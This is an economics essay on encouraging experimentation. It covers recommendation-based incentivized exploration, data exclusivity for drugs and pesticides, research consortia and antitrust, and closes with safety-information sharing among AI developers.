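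The amount of detail in a report determines what rivals can learn from it. Suppose an option is good with probability 1/2, and half of all projects run out of money before producing a result. The rest continue if the option is good and stop if it is bad. A rival that hears only that a project has stopped lowers its belief that the option is good to 1/3, which is low enough for a firm in the four-firm example to give up. If the report also gives the reason, the rival's belief stays at 1/2 when the money ran out and falls to zero when the trial failed. Reporting only that a project has stopped can therefore make firms abandon good options as well as bad ones.

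A useful report of a failure includes what the firm tested, under what conditions and why it stopped. It can usually leave out manufacturing methods and plans for the next product. Before the trial starts, the firm should register the outcome it intends to measure, and the regulator should keep every later change visible.

Firms also need a reason to report facts that others can use against them. Suppose that reporting an injury costs a firm an expected 5 in lawsuits, while concealing it carries a 10% chance of a fine of 20. The firm will conceal the injury, because the expected fine is only 2. The regulator could raise the fine above 50 or find more concealed cases. It could also bar claimants from using the report as evidence, which would encourage reporting if it cut the expected cost of lawsuits below 2. This protection should cover only the report. If it also covered the conduct that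 caused the injury, the firm would have less reason to run its trials safely, and injured people could lose their claim to compensation.

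## Steering trials through recommendations and withheld information

An agency that receives everyone's results can use them to advise each newcomer, and by withholding some of what it knows, it can get people to run trials they would otherwise refuse. This is called incentivized exploration. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes the usual setting. People arrive one after another, and each chooses once between options of unknown quality. A platform such as Yelp, Netflix or the navigation app Waze records every choice and its result. It can recommend an option, but it can't order anyone to take it and doesn't pay them.

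Unlike the four firms, nobody here can put off a trial until others have run it, because each person chooses only once. There are still too few trials because only the people who come later benefit from what a trial reveals.

### A recommendation worth following

Suppose two options each pay a fixed but unknown amount, so a single trial reveals an option's value. Option A pays either 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. Option B pays 6 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.5. The first person picks A.

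If the platform discloses everything, the second person tries B only when A paid 0. When A paid 4, nobody ever tries B, even though it has a 1/4 chance of paying everyone 6.

Now suppose the platform keeps A's result to itself. It recommends B whenever A paid 0, and with probability *r* when A paid 4. The second person knows this rule but not the result. If A paid 0, obeying gains her 1.5. If A paid 4, it costs her 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. She does best to obey as long as

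1/2 × 1.5 ≥ 1/2 × *r* × 2.5,

or *r* ≤ 0.6. At *r* = 0.6, she tries B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, instead of 0.5.

The third person is easier to persuade, because a recommendation of B may mean that the second person tried it and found it better. His expected gain from this possibility is 0.9. There is also a 0.2 chance that A's value is 4 and nobody has tried B yet. If the platform always recommends B in that case, he loses an expected 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The gain is larger than the loss, so he follows the recommendation. From the fourth person on, the platform knows the value of both options and recommends the better one.

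| Expected payoff | No information | Full disclosure | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second person | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Third person | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.40 |
| Each later person | 2.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

Compared with full disclosure, the second and third people lose 1.1 between them, and each person after them gains 0.25. The group's total gains exceed its losses from the eighth person onward.

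### What the best policy achieves in a large population

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) works out the best policy when an option's reward can take any value within a range. The platform sets a series of rising thresholds, so that somebody tries B sooner when A's reward is lower. The second person tries B if A's reward was below the first threshold, the third tries it if the reward was between the first and the second, and so on.

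In the paper's example, A yields anything from −1 to 5 and B anything from −5 to 5, with all amounts equally likely. Under full disclosure, the second person tries B only if A yielded less than 0. Recommendations raise this threshold to 1. By the paper's formula, the thresholds for the third, fourth and fifth people are 2.46, 3.57 and 4.45, and the sixth person tries B in all remaining cases. The paper's own calculation covers every case by the fourth person, but it overstates the chance that the second person found B to be better.

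The number of people the platform has to steer doesn't grow with the population. In the first example, once the second person has chosen, the remaining expected loss is 0.5, the difference between the average payoffs of A and B. The third person would accept a loss of up to 0.9, so he can bear all of it. Kremer, Mansour and Perry prove that with *T* people, the average loss compared with a planner who could give orders shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. If results are noisy, the platform has to test each option on a group of people, and the average loss under their scheme shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/3).

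The policy works only if A's reward might be lower than B's average. If A's reward were either 1.6 or 2.4, it would always exceed B's average of 1.5, so nobody would follow a recommendation to be the first to try B.

People are more willing to follow a recommendation to explore if they don't know their place in line. Someone who is equally likely to be anywhere in line expects the average payoff, so she is willing to follow whatever policy makes that average highest. If drivers know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour, the best policy is to ask at most the first driver in each period to explore.

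### When results come in slowly

One trial is rarely enough to tell whether a film or song is good. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, modeled a platform that learns about a new product gradually. Good news proves that the product is good, and it arrives faster when more people try the product. The platform also learns from its own research, as the music service Pandora does by hiring musicologists to classify songs.

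Once good news arrives, the platform recommends the product to everyone. Until then, it recommends the product to a randomly chosen fraction of users, who can't tell whether there has been any news. Let *p*₀ be the initial belief that the product is good, *p* the platform's belief if no news has arrived, and *c* the cost of trying the product, where a good one is worth 1 and a bad one nothing. If *c* exceeds *p*₀, the largest fraction that users will tolerate is

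(1 − *c*)(*p*₀ − *p*) / [(1 − *p*₀)(*c* − *p*)].

When the product is released, *p* equals *p*₀ and the fraction is zero, because users know that the platform hasn't had time to learn anything. As time passes, users think good news is more likely to have arrived, so the platform can recommend the product to more of them even when none has arrived.

In one of Che and Hörner's numerical cases, half of all products are good and trying one costs 2/3, so nobody would try one unprompted. The share of users to whom the platform recommends the product without good news rises from zero to 31%, and the platform gives up when its belief that the product is good falls to 0.35. By their formulas, a planner who could give orders would stop at the same belief but reach it after 0.61 units of time instead of 1.80. With full disclosure, no user tries the product before good news arrives, and the platform's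 own research takes 3.03 units to reach that belief. Recommendations therefore recover much of the lost time, but they depend on the platform's research, because without it the platform would never have any news to report and users would ignore its recommendations.

Public recommendations, such as published ratings, work less well. If the platform started a campaign on a fixed date without news, users would realize that it wasn't based on news. The platform therefore has to start the campaign at a random time, and learning is slower on average.

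### More options, unknown beliefs and selected data

These policies require the platform to know what people believe about the options. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis relaxed this requirement in 2015. In one version of their method, the platform needs to know only how people rank the options and roughly what payoffs they expect.

Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, go further by allowing people to disagree with one another and not requiring the platform to know their beliefs. Their learning algorithms do well in hindsight, meaning that over any long stretch of time, replacing every recommendation of B with some other option would hardly have raised the average payoff. A person who doesn't know where she is in that stretch therefore has almost nothing to gain by choosing another option when B is recommended. She may know that she is roughly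 the 113,000th customer, as long as she could be off by about 500 either way. The result also requires her to think that every option has a real chance of being the best and that payoffs change slowly.

Having many options makes it harder to get started. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024) favours a standard algorithm that draws one possible state of the world from its current beliefs and recommends the option that would be best in that state. But people follow its advice only once the platform has enough initial data, which it may have to pay for. The number of initial trials needed can grow exponentially with the number of characteristics that describe an option. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) shows that the growth is only polynomial when the possible options fill a ball in the space of those characteristics.

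People may also distrust a recommendation that comes without reasons. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) proposes showing them real but selected past results instead. The platform divides early users into "focus groups" and shows each user only results from her own group. In some groups, A will do badly by chance, and somebody there will try B. If this happens in any one group with probability 0.2, the chance that somebody in ten groups tries B is 89%. Later users see results from several groups, so one group's bad luck doesn't mislead everyone.

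### Trust, outside information and repeat players

The platform has to keep its promise about how often it recommends untested options. In the first example, trying B after A yielded 4 loses 2.5 once and gains each later person an expected 0.5. When more than five people remain, the platform would therefore like to recommend B every time instead of 60% of the time. A person who suspects this will ignore the recommendation, and she can't tell from a single message whether the platform is following its rule. Che and Hörner suggest that a platform can build a reputation by limiting how many titles it recommends. A public agency could let an auditor inspect its algorithm. It could also publish the rule without weakening it, since the theory already assumes that everyone knows it.

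These models assume that the platform aims to do what is best for its users overall. But a website that earns money from each booking may recommend untested hotels for other reasons.

The scheme also works less well if people share their results. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) give a case in which exploration still succeeds when each person has a 1/2 chance of privately knowing the past results. Informed people refuse to try the untested option, but the platform can repeat the recommendation until an uninformed person accepts. In the first example, a 1/2 chance of knowing would lower the chance that the second person tries B from 0.8 to 0.65. If everyone knows the past results, as they would under the publication duties in the previous section, the platform cannot withhold them and the scheme fails.

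Full disclosure may be the best policy even without such leaks. According to Hörner's *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, this can happen when the platform can't observe what a trial costs each person, or when people can choose when to receive a recommendation.

Some agencies see people's choices but not the results, such as a health care organization's medical director, who may see what doctors prescribe long before learning how the patients fare. In *Crowd Learning without Herding*, Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2015) ask how such a director can get doctors to investigate a treatment instead of copying one another. Under the best policy, the director starts by disclosing everything. When doctors would otherwise stop investigating too early, the director withholds some information and sometimes asks for an investigation that isn't needed, so that doctors can't infer what the others chose.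 Once the drawbacks of doing this outweigh the benefits, the director discloses everything again. The director can carry out this policy through public announcements alone, but the doctors still learn less than they would if the director could order them to investigate.

These models are a poor fit for a handful of large firms that make repeated choices. A firm that has used A and received 4 already knows what the agency needs to hide. Competitors also watch one another, hire one another's staff and share suppliers, so other firms' results are likely to leak.

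Repeated choices also bring back free-riding, which Kremer, Mansour and Perry rule out by letting each person act only once. If four firms choose every month and the agency recommends B to one of them, that firm can refuse and wait for the agency to persuade another. It may also misreport its own results to influence what the agency tells its rivals.

Repeated dealings make it easier for firms to check whether the agency keeps its promises. But an agency that loses the trust of one of four firms loses a quarter of its experimenters, whereas Waze has millions of drivers and can lose one with little effect. With so few firms, it seems more practical to have them all keep their results private until an agreed date, as in the previous section, provided they start out optimistic enough.

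### Whether steering is fair

When A is worth 4, the platform in the first example recommends B to the second person 60% of the time, despite knowing that B is worth only 1.5 on average. According to Kremer, Mansour and Perry, Waze's president admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. In *Do you trust recommendations?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2018), Hörner warns that users may realize that a service is treating them as "guinea pigs". Steering patients this way could damage their health, a more serious harm than the ten minutes a driver might lose.

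The second person would have expected 2.75 if the platform had told her what it knew. The defence that she is no worse off than she would be without the platform, since she expects 2 either way, therefore doesn't answer the objection.

A better defence is that people would agree to the policy in advance. Someone who doesn't know her position in a sequence of 100 people expects to gain 0.23 from it, compared with full disclosure. But this argument is weak when people know their position, as the first patients to receive a new drug usually would, or when the same people always go first.

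Defenders can also point out that nobody in the models is deceived if the rule is public, because following the advice is still in each person's interest given what she knows. In practice, though, most people probably take "recommended for you" to mean that the platform knows of nothing better. A doctor who withheld evidence that another treatment worked better would also deny the patient informed consent, even if the hospital had published its policy.

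Full disclosure can do harm too. Kremer, Mansour and Perry cite an Israeli court order that made the government reveal the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The results were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to have the operation abroad. Transplants in Israel virtually stopped, so the hospitals had little chance to learn or to show that they were better than the results suggested. Still, it is hard to argue that parents should have chosen a surgeon without seeing the figures.

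Hörner suggests in the interview that firms try to subsidize people who receive skewed recommendations. In the first example, a payment of 0.5 would get the second person to try B for certain if the agency didn't tell her what A yielded. If it did tell her, it would have to pay her 2.5 whenever A yielded 4, or 1.25 on average. Telling her therefore costs an extra 0.75 on average, which the agency pays only once. Among 100 people, that is less than 0.01 each. When a trial could seriously hurt someone, an agency with any budget should tell her what it knows and pay her to go first.

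## Exclusive rights over trial data

An agency that can't afford to pay whoever runs the first trial can offer an exclusive right instead. Medicines and pesticides need official approval before anyone can sell them, and the first company to apply has to submit evidence from trials. Data exclusivity bars the regulator from using that evidence to approve rival companies' copies for a set period. Buyers fund the reward by paying a higher price until the period ends.

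### Data that rivals can read but not use

A patent protects an invention, while data exclusivity protects the evidence about a product. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* explains that an American patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, whereas exclusivity begins when the agency approves the drug. If approval comes 12 years after filing, the patent has only eight years left, but the company still gets the full period of exclusivity.

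Data exclusivity doesn't require secrecy. Rivals can read the results and use them to plan their next trials, but they can't rely on them in an application for approval. A regulator can therefore require the first company to publish its results and still leave it much of its head start.

Data exclusivity doesn't stop a rival from running its own trials and submitting the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* (2019) contrasts it with marketing exclusivity, under which the regulator must refuse the same product for the same use even if the rival has its own data. In practice the two often have the same effect, because trials cost so much. Where trials are cheap enough to repeat, data exclusivity can lead to duplicates that produce no new knowledge. In medicine, a duplicate may also deny some patients a treatment that researchers already know works.

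### How long the right has to last

Suppose a trial costs 100 and succeeds with probability 1/2. A success earns 25 a year for as long as the company has exclusivity and nothing afterwards. The expected income is 12.5 a year, so without discounting the company needs eight years of exclusivity to break even on average.

At a discount rate of 5%, with income arriving at the end of each year, the term *T* has to satisfy

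12.5 × (1 − 1.05^(−*T*)) / 0.05 = 100,

which makes it about 10.5 years. If sales start three years after the company pays for the trial, the term has to be 12.7 years.

A longer term does little to encourage trials that are unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the break-even term without the delay rises from 10.5 years to 33. Below a chance of 1/5, no term is long enough, because even a permanent income of 25 a year is worth only 500 today. A regulator that wants companies to run such trials therefore needs another remedy.

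### Medicines in the United States and the EU

In the United States, a drug with a new active ingredient gets five years of exclusivity, and a change to an approved drug gets three if it requires a new clinical trial. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years of marketing exclusivity for that disease. Biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms, get 12 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Certain drugs for serious infections get five years on top of their other exclusivity.

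National Law Review's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains the EU's current "8+2+1" formula. For eight years, nobody else may refer to the company's data. For two more years, called market protection, copies still can't be sold. The company can earn one further year by showing that its medicine brings a significant benefit in treating another condition.

The European Parliament adopted a pharmaceutical reform on 25 November 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). It enters into force on 23 December, and Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026) reports that most of it will apply from December 2028. The reform keeps the eight years of data protection but cuts basic market protection from two years to one. A company can earn back the lost year and can still get the extra year for another condition, so the maximum remains 11 years.

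The table applies these terms to the trial in the example, at a discount rate of 5%.

| Years of exclusivity | Where the term applies | Expected income from the trial | Chance of success needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | US, new trial of an approved drug | 34 | Can't cover it |
| 5 | US, new active ingredient | 54 | 92% |
| 7 | US, rare disease | 72 | 69% |
| 9 | EU, new basic term | 89 | 56% |
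| 10 | EU, current basic term | 97 | 52% |
| 11 | EU, maximum under both sets of rules | 104 | 48% |
| 12 | US, biologics | 111 | 45% |

This doesn't show that the American terms are too short, since many drugs also have patents. The five-year term also delays copies for more than five years in practice, because the FDA usually can't accept an application for a copy until the term ends, and then needs time to review it.

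The EU reform uses the conditional year to reward particular kinds of evidence. According to Mondaq's *Final Text Of The Reform To The EU Regulatory Framework* (2026), a medicine qualifies if it meets an unmet medical need. A medicine with a new active substance can also qualify through comparative trials, if the company either tests how well it works in more than one member state or applies for EU approval no later than 90 days after applying elsewhere.

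In the example, a tenth year of exclusivity is worth 15 today if the medicine succeeds, or about 8 before anyone knows whether it will. A company would therefore spend up to 8 more on a comparative trial, minus an allowance for the risk that its medicine turns out no better than the existing one. The extra year is worth ten times as much for a medicine that earns ten times as much, so the rule gives the largest rewards for comparisons of the best-selling medicines, which may not be the ones doctors most need.

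The rule change also gives companies a reason to apply sooner. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that medicines keep the old terms if the company applies within 24 months of the reform's entry into force. A company that doesn't qualify for the conditional year gets ten years of protection if it applies just before that deadline and nine if it applies just after.

New antibiotics need a different reward, because doctors should use them sparingly and sales will be low. From the day it enters into force, the reform offers their developers a voucher for an extra year of data protection on one medicine of the holder's choice. Council of the EU's *The pharma package* adds that the developer can sell the voucher to another company. The size of the reward depends on the sales of an unrelated medicine rather than on how much the antibiotic is used, and that medicine's buyers have to pay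 for it.

### Pesticides and chemicals

American pesticide law gives the owner of qualifying data ten years of exclusive use. During that time, other companies need the owner's permission to use the data, and afterward they can use the data if they pay. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021) says Congress gave companies these rights because the required data can be very costly. EPA can add up to three years if the owner registers the pesticide for additional minor uses, which might otherwise not repay the cost of testing.

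A separate right to compensation lasts for 15 years after a company submits its data. Where exclusive use has expired or never applied, another company can rely on the data without the owner's consent if it has first offered to pay. If that company fails to meet its obligations, EPA can deny its application or cancel its registration.

The two companies can negotiate the price. If they can't agree, the law requires binding arbitration but gives the arbitrators no method for calculating the amount. Pesticide companies challenged this arrangement in the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1985. That September, the industry's trade association met to discuss compensation, and the trade press reported "sharply divergent opinions", according to an article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*.

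REACH, the EU's chemicals law, puts more weight on avoiding repeated tests, especially on animals. Companies that make or import the same substance generally have to register it jointly. A newcomer must ask for existing tests on vertebrate animals instead of repeating them, and both sides must make every effort to share the cost in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they can't agree, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer refer to the tests, and the owner can claim a share of the cost in a national court. Since 2016, owners have had to itemize their costs, so newcomers can see what they are paying for. Other registrants can use a study summary for free once 12 years have passed since it was submitted.

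Pesticide and chemical companies have to supply safety data to sell their products, so these laws mainly have to settle who pays for the data. Compensation has to be higher to encourage trials that companies could choose not to run.

### What later users should pay

Suppose four companies could all use the result of the trial that costs 100, and they agree to split the cost equally if it succeeds. After a success, the company that ran the trial gets 25 from each of the other three. After a failure, it bears the full 100, because nobody pays to use a failed trial. Half of such trials fail, so the company that goes first expects to pay 62.5 while each company that waits expects to pay 12.5, and all four would rather wait.

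To remove this advantage, an arbitrator has to divide the cost by the chance of success before splitting it. Each company's share after a success is then 50, and every company, including the first, expects to bear 25. A newcomer will object that four shares of 50 add up to twice what the trial cost, and an arbitrator who looks only at receipts may agree. The share should also include interest, because at 5%, a payment of 25 that arrives ten years late is worth only 15.

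Another approach is to base the payment on the result's value to the user. In the four-firm example, a success is worth 1 to each of the other firms. If each pays the successful firm 1, a firm receives the whole value of any discovery it makes, so it keeps running trials until the belief falls to 1/6, as the planner would. Firms no longer benefit from waiting for others' results, because they pay as much as they gain. This achieves the efficient benchmark without public money, and everyone can use the discovery immediately.

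It is hard to find out what the result is worth. If the arbitrator sets the payment at 0.5, the firms stop at a belief of 0.22 and again have a reason to wait. If the payment is above 1, the other firms won't use the discovery. Those firms also have a reason to understate their gains, so arbitrators may prefer a rule based on cost, which is less accurate but lets them check the figures in the accounts.

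### What buyers paid for an old drug

Colchicine, a treatment for gout, was sold in the United States before the FDA existed and had never gone through the trials the agency now requires. *Colchicine brand switching in FMF patients* (Jagger and McGonagle, 2013) describes how one company took it through the approval process. When the FDA approved that version in 2009, it also announced a ban on five unapproved brands. The sudden change of brand caused what the paper calls a therapeutic crisis for people with familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that colchicine also treats.

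The company sued to remove the other versions from the market and raised the price from $0.09 a pill to $4.85, according to a study by Kesselheim and Solomon that *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* summarizes. They calculated that the new brand could cost insurance programmes up to $50 million more a year.

Exclusivity would have done less damage if the cheap versions had stayed on sale. According to *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, the ban on them followed from a programme the FDA announced in 2006 to remove old, unapproved drugs with safety problems. The programme had a legitimate purpose, and trials of an old drug can reveal better doses or unknown dangers. But the company's reward depended on how many people already took colchicine, not on how much the trials taught doctors. At $50 million a year, even three years of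 higher prices would have cost insurers $150 million.

Regulators can limit this by giving familiar substances a shorter period of exclusivity. Under the EU reform, a rare-disease medicine normally gets nine years of market exclusivity, but only four if its active substance is already in well-established medical use. Regulators could also leave older versions on sale unless they have evidence that those versions are dangerous.

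It is harder to tell how many additional trials a longer term produces, because all drugs of the same type usually get the same term, which leaves no comparison group, and patents often cover the same years. The cost to buyers is easier to estimate. American law gives a company six more months of protection if it completes studies in children at the FDA's request. Nelson and colleagues, in the same review, estimated that a six-month extension cost Utah's Medicaid programme $2.2 million for three classes of drugs. To justify such a cost, a legislature would also need to know how many of the studies companies would have run without the extension.

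### Failed trials and products that need no approval

Exclusivity rewards only evidence that gets a product approved. A company that publishes a failed trial earns nothing for sparing its rivals from repeating it. Compulsory sharing doesn't help, because nobody needs to cite a failed trial in an application for approval.

The American extension for studies in children partly avoids this problem because a company gets it for completing the studies, even if they show no benefit. A company whose product earns 25 a year would get 12.5 from the six extra months. But the extension only lengthens existing protection, so a new company without a product gets nothing.

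The right also does little when people can use a discovery without a new approval. If a company proves that an old medicine works against another disease, doctors can often prescribe the cheap version already on sale. An oil company whose well reveals a new field can't stop its neighbours from drilling next to it, because their permits don't depend on its data. A legislature could extend data exclusivity to such cases only by requiring approval based on trial evidence. That would add costs and delays for every company, so it makes sense only where the products are dangerous enough to need approval anyway.

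## Pooling trials in a research consortium

Firms in a research consortium agree before a trial begins to share both its results and its cost, so the others help pay for it even if it fails. Exclusive rights, by contrast, earn a firm money only if its trial succeeds. A consortium can work without public money, but it is hard to get every firm to join and stay.

### Why members act like the planner

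In the four-firm example, a last short trial at belief *p* costs 1 − 2*p* per unit of time and brings each firm an expected gain of *p*. If four members split the cost, each of them wants the trial as long as

*p* > (1 − 2*p*)/4,

or *p* > 1/6, which is where the planner stops. A member pays its quarter whoever runs the trial, so it gains nothing by letting another go first, and all four can work at full speed.

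Sharing results without sharing costs raises a firm's average payoff only from 1.13 to 1.15, as the first section showed, while members of a full pool get 1.27.

### Why a member would leave

The 1.27 is the safe option's 1 plus an average gain of 0.27 from experimenting. At the starting belief of 1/2, the risky option pays 1 on average, the same as the safe one, so members neither gain nor lose on average until the date when they would give up. After that date, they gain only if they have had a success and can keep earning 2 instead of 1. Four members would give up after 0.40 units of time without a success. The chance that the option is good and they have had a success by then is 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4. An extra income of 1 starting at that date is worth e^(−0.40) = 0.67 today, so each member gains 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27.

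Suppose one firm leaves but can still see the results. The other three split the cost three ways and stop when *p* = (1 − 2*p*)/3. Their belief reaches that point, 1/5, after 0.46 units of time. They have a 0.375 chance of a success by then, and the extra income from that date on is worth 0.63, so each gains 0.24.

The firm that left earns the safe income until one of the three succeeds, and then switches immediately. It has the same 0.375 chance of gaining, but its extra income starts at the moment of success and is worth 0.84 on average. It therefore gains 0.32 on average, more than it did as a member.

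| Firms in the pool | Stopping belief | Chance of finding a good option | Payoff per member | Payoff for a firm that stays out and watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | 80% | 1.27 | – |
| 3 | 1/5 | 75% | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 67% | 1.19 | 1.27 |

A second firm would then leave too, because a firm gets more from watching a pool of two (1.27) than from belonging to a pool of three (1.24). With two members left, a firm gains practically nothing by leaving. A voluntary pool whose results are public may therefore shrink to half the industry, which is still better for everyone than having no pool.

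### Keeping everyone in

The obvious remedy is to give results only to members. A firm that leaves then has to learn alone and gets 1.13, so nobody leaves.

But outsiders may be able to work out the results from what members do. If the members are still using the risky option after the date when they would have given up without a success, they must have had one. An outsider could run some trials of its own, check what the members are doing on that date, and get 1.27, as much as a member. Keeping reports confidential is therefore not enough if everyone can see which technology the members use.

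Another remedy is a pool that forms only if all four firms join. A firm that refuses then gets 1.15 instead of 1.27. But the other three would be better off going ahead without it, since they would get 1.24 each, and a firm that expects them to do so will refuse. A funder can make the condition believable by offering a grant only to a complete pool. Paying each member 0.05 would be enough to make staying as good as leaving. With a shadow cost of public funds of 0.25, the grant would cost the economy 0.05 in total, while having four members instead of two is worth about 0.15.

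Equal cost shares can also break up a pool if some members benefit less than others. A firm that gains half as much from a success would want to stop at a belief of 1/4. If members pay in proportion to what they stand to gain, they agree again on when to stop.

Members also need to be able to check that the others are doing their share. Otherwise, they have the same reasons to slack as the partners in Bonatti and Hörner's model. Paying cash into a joint laboratory helps, because a missing payment is easier to notice than a half-hearted trial.

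### When the members are rivals

The classic theory of research joint ventures covers firms whose success takes customers from one another. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) modeled two firms that sell the same product and do research to cut their costs. Each unit of research lowers the firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by β, the share that leaks to the rival.

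With a simple linear demand curve, the rival's output changes by (2β − 1)/3. It rises by 2β/3 because the rival's own cost has fallen, and falls by 1/3 because its competitor's cost has fallen. When β is above 1/2, research helps the rival on balance, so two firms that set their research budgets together do more research than they would separately, and they do less when β is below 1/2.

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, distinguished sharing results from setting budgets jointly. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a firm that sets its own budget earns a private return on research proportional to 2 − β. Full sharing raises β to 1, which halves the return compared with no leakage. If the firms also set their budgets together, the return is proportional to 1 + β, which full sharing raises to 2, because they count the cost savings to both firms. Kamien,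 Muller and Zang likewise found that sharing results without coordinating budgets leads to less technical progress and higher prices than independent research. Firms that did both, but still competed for customers, generally produced the largest combined benefit for themselves and consumers.

Cooperation isn't always the stronger remedy. Besanko and colleagues cite work by Hinloopen, who used a similar model and found that subsidies raise research more than permission to cooperate does. Their own model allows for both. They compare the highest matching subsidy that passes their cautious max-min rule when firms compete and when firms form a consortium. For a consortium, this rate is

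*m* = [*C*/(1 + γ)] / [*C*/(1 + γ) + *W* + (*N* − 1)*L*],

where *W* is the value of a breakthrough to the firm that makes it, *L* its value to each other firm, *C* its value to consumers, and γ the shadow cost of public funds. The subsidy has to cover only what consumers gain, because the members already take account of one another's gains.

In the four-firm example, consumers gain nothing, so the consortium needs no subsidy. If consumers gain 6 and the shadow cost is 0.25, the subsidy rate is 71% for competing firms and 44% for a consortium. The consortium also continues slightly longer, to a belief of 0.093 instead of 0.098. Besanko and colleagues find that it works more intensively because no member waits for another.

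The comparison assumes that consumers gain as much from a consortium's breakthrough as from a competitor's. It also assumes that the consortium includes every firm and that its members keep to the agreement.

A consortium can also hold research back. Suppose each of the four firms loses customers worth 0.5 when another succeeds. A success is then worth 3 to the firm that makes it, but only 1.5 to the four together. At a belief of 1/2, a pool would expect to gain 0.75 from a unit of trial time that costs 1, so it would run no trials. If consumers gain 6 from a success, a planner would continue until the belief fell to 0.13. A regulator should therefore ask whether members would welcome one another's discoveries. If they wouldn't, the pool is probably a way of agreeing not to compete.

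### What SEMATECH did to research spending

In 1987, 14 American semiconductor companies formed the consortium SEMATECH to improve manufacturing technology, with about $100 million a year from the federal government. In *High-tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members with other American semiconductor companies and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year.

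Besanko and colleagues list this among the studies in which subsidies crowded out private research. But spending would also fall if members had previously been repeating one another's work in secret. Four firms that learn alone run 0.69 units of trial time each, or 2.77 in total. A pool of four runs 1.61 units, about two fifths less, yet each firm's chance of finding a good option rises from 50% to 80%.

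Irwin and Klenow favoured this explanation, which raises the question of why the government should pay. If members save money by pooling, they have reason to fund the consortium themselves, and SEMATECH did continue after federal funding ended in 1996. The spending figures can't show how many useful trials SEMATECH added. A funder who wants to know that could ask a consortium to record which experiments its members ran before and after joining.

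### Whether cooperation spreads to prices

People who meet regularly to plan research can also discuss prices. Goeree and Helland looked for signs of this in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* In 1993 the US Justice Department gave cartel members more reason to confess. This made price-fixing riskier but left the benefits of joint research unchanged, so it shouldn't have affected companies that joined ventures only for the research. Goeree and Helland estimate that the change made computer and semiconductor manufacturers about a third less likely to join a research venture. This suggests that collusion was part of the attraction for some companies, though it doesn't identify any venture that fixed prices.

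A joint laboratory with its own staff poses less risk than regular meetings between the members' sales or product managers. Members can also report costs to an independent accountant, who tells each member only what it owes.

### What competition law allows

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research in two ways. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the members notify the authorities within 90 days of making their agreement, anyone who later sues them can recover only actual damages, not the usual triple amount. The Act doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't require. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection partial.

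The EU exempts many research agreements from its ban on restrictive agreements. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they make the agreement, and all parties must have access to the results. Fixing prices or limiting output generally removes the exemption.

The full pool in the example would reach the efficient benchmark, but it falls outside the exemption because its four firms make up the whole industry, far above the 25% threshold. It isn't automatically illegal, but the members have to show that its benefits justify it. Withholding results from outsiders helps keep the pool together, but it raises a further concern because it can shut out a competitor. Letting any firm join by paying its share solves much of this problem, since the threat of exclusion still gives firms a reason to join and no firm has to be excluded.

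American companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the government withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that it had issued in 2000. The agencies were still working on new ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026, but four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Lent and Schwartz (2026) treat the withdrawal as a sign of the limits of such guidance in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*. A consortium that plans to run trials for ten years can't count on a letter to last that long.

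### What AI developers share

The main pool among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, all its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By the Forum's own assessment, this has helped members make their models safer. In a brief published in May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a system combining all three could do none of them well.

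Under the agreement, members share what they already know, but its three categories don't clearly cover a safety method that a developer tried without success. It also doesn't require anyone to run new trials or help pay for them. In the four-firm example, firms that share only results get less than a fifth of the gain they would get from sharing both results and costs.

OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the findings. Each paid for trials that were useful to the other, but the exchange covered only tests of finished models and did not fund research on new safety methods.

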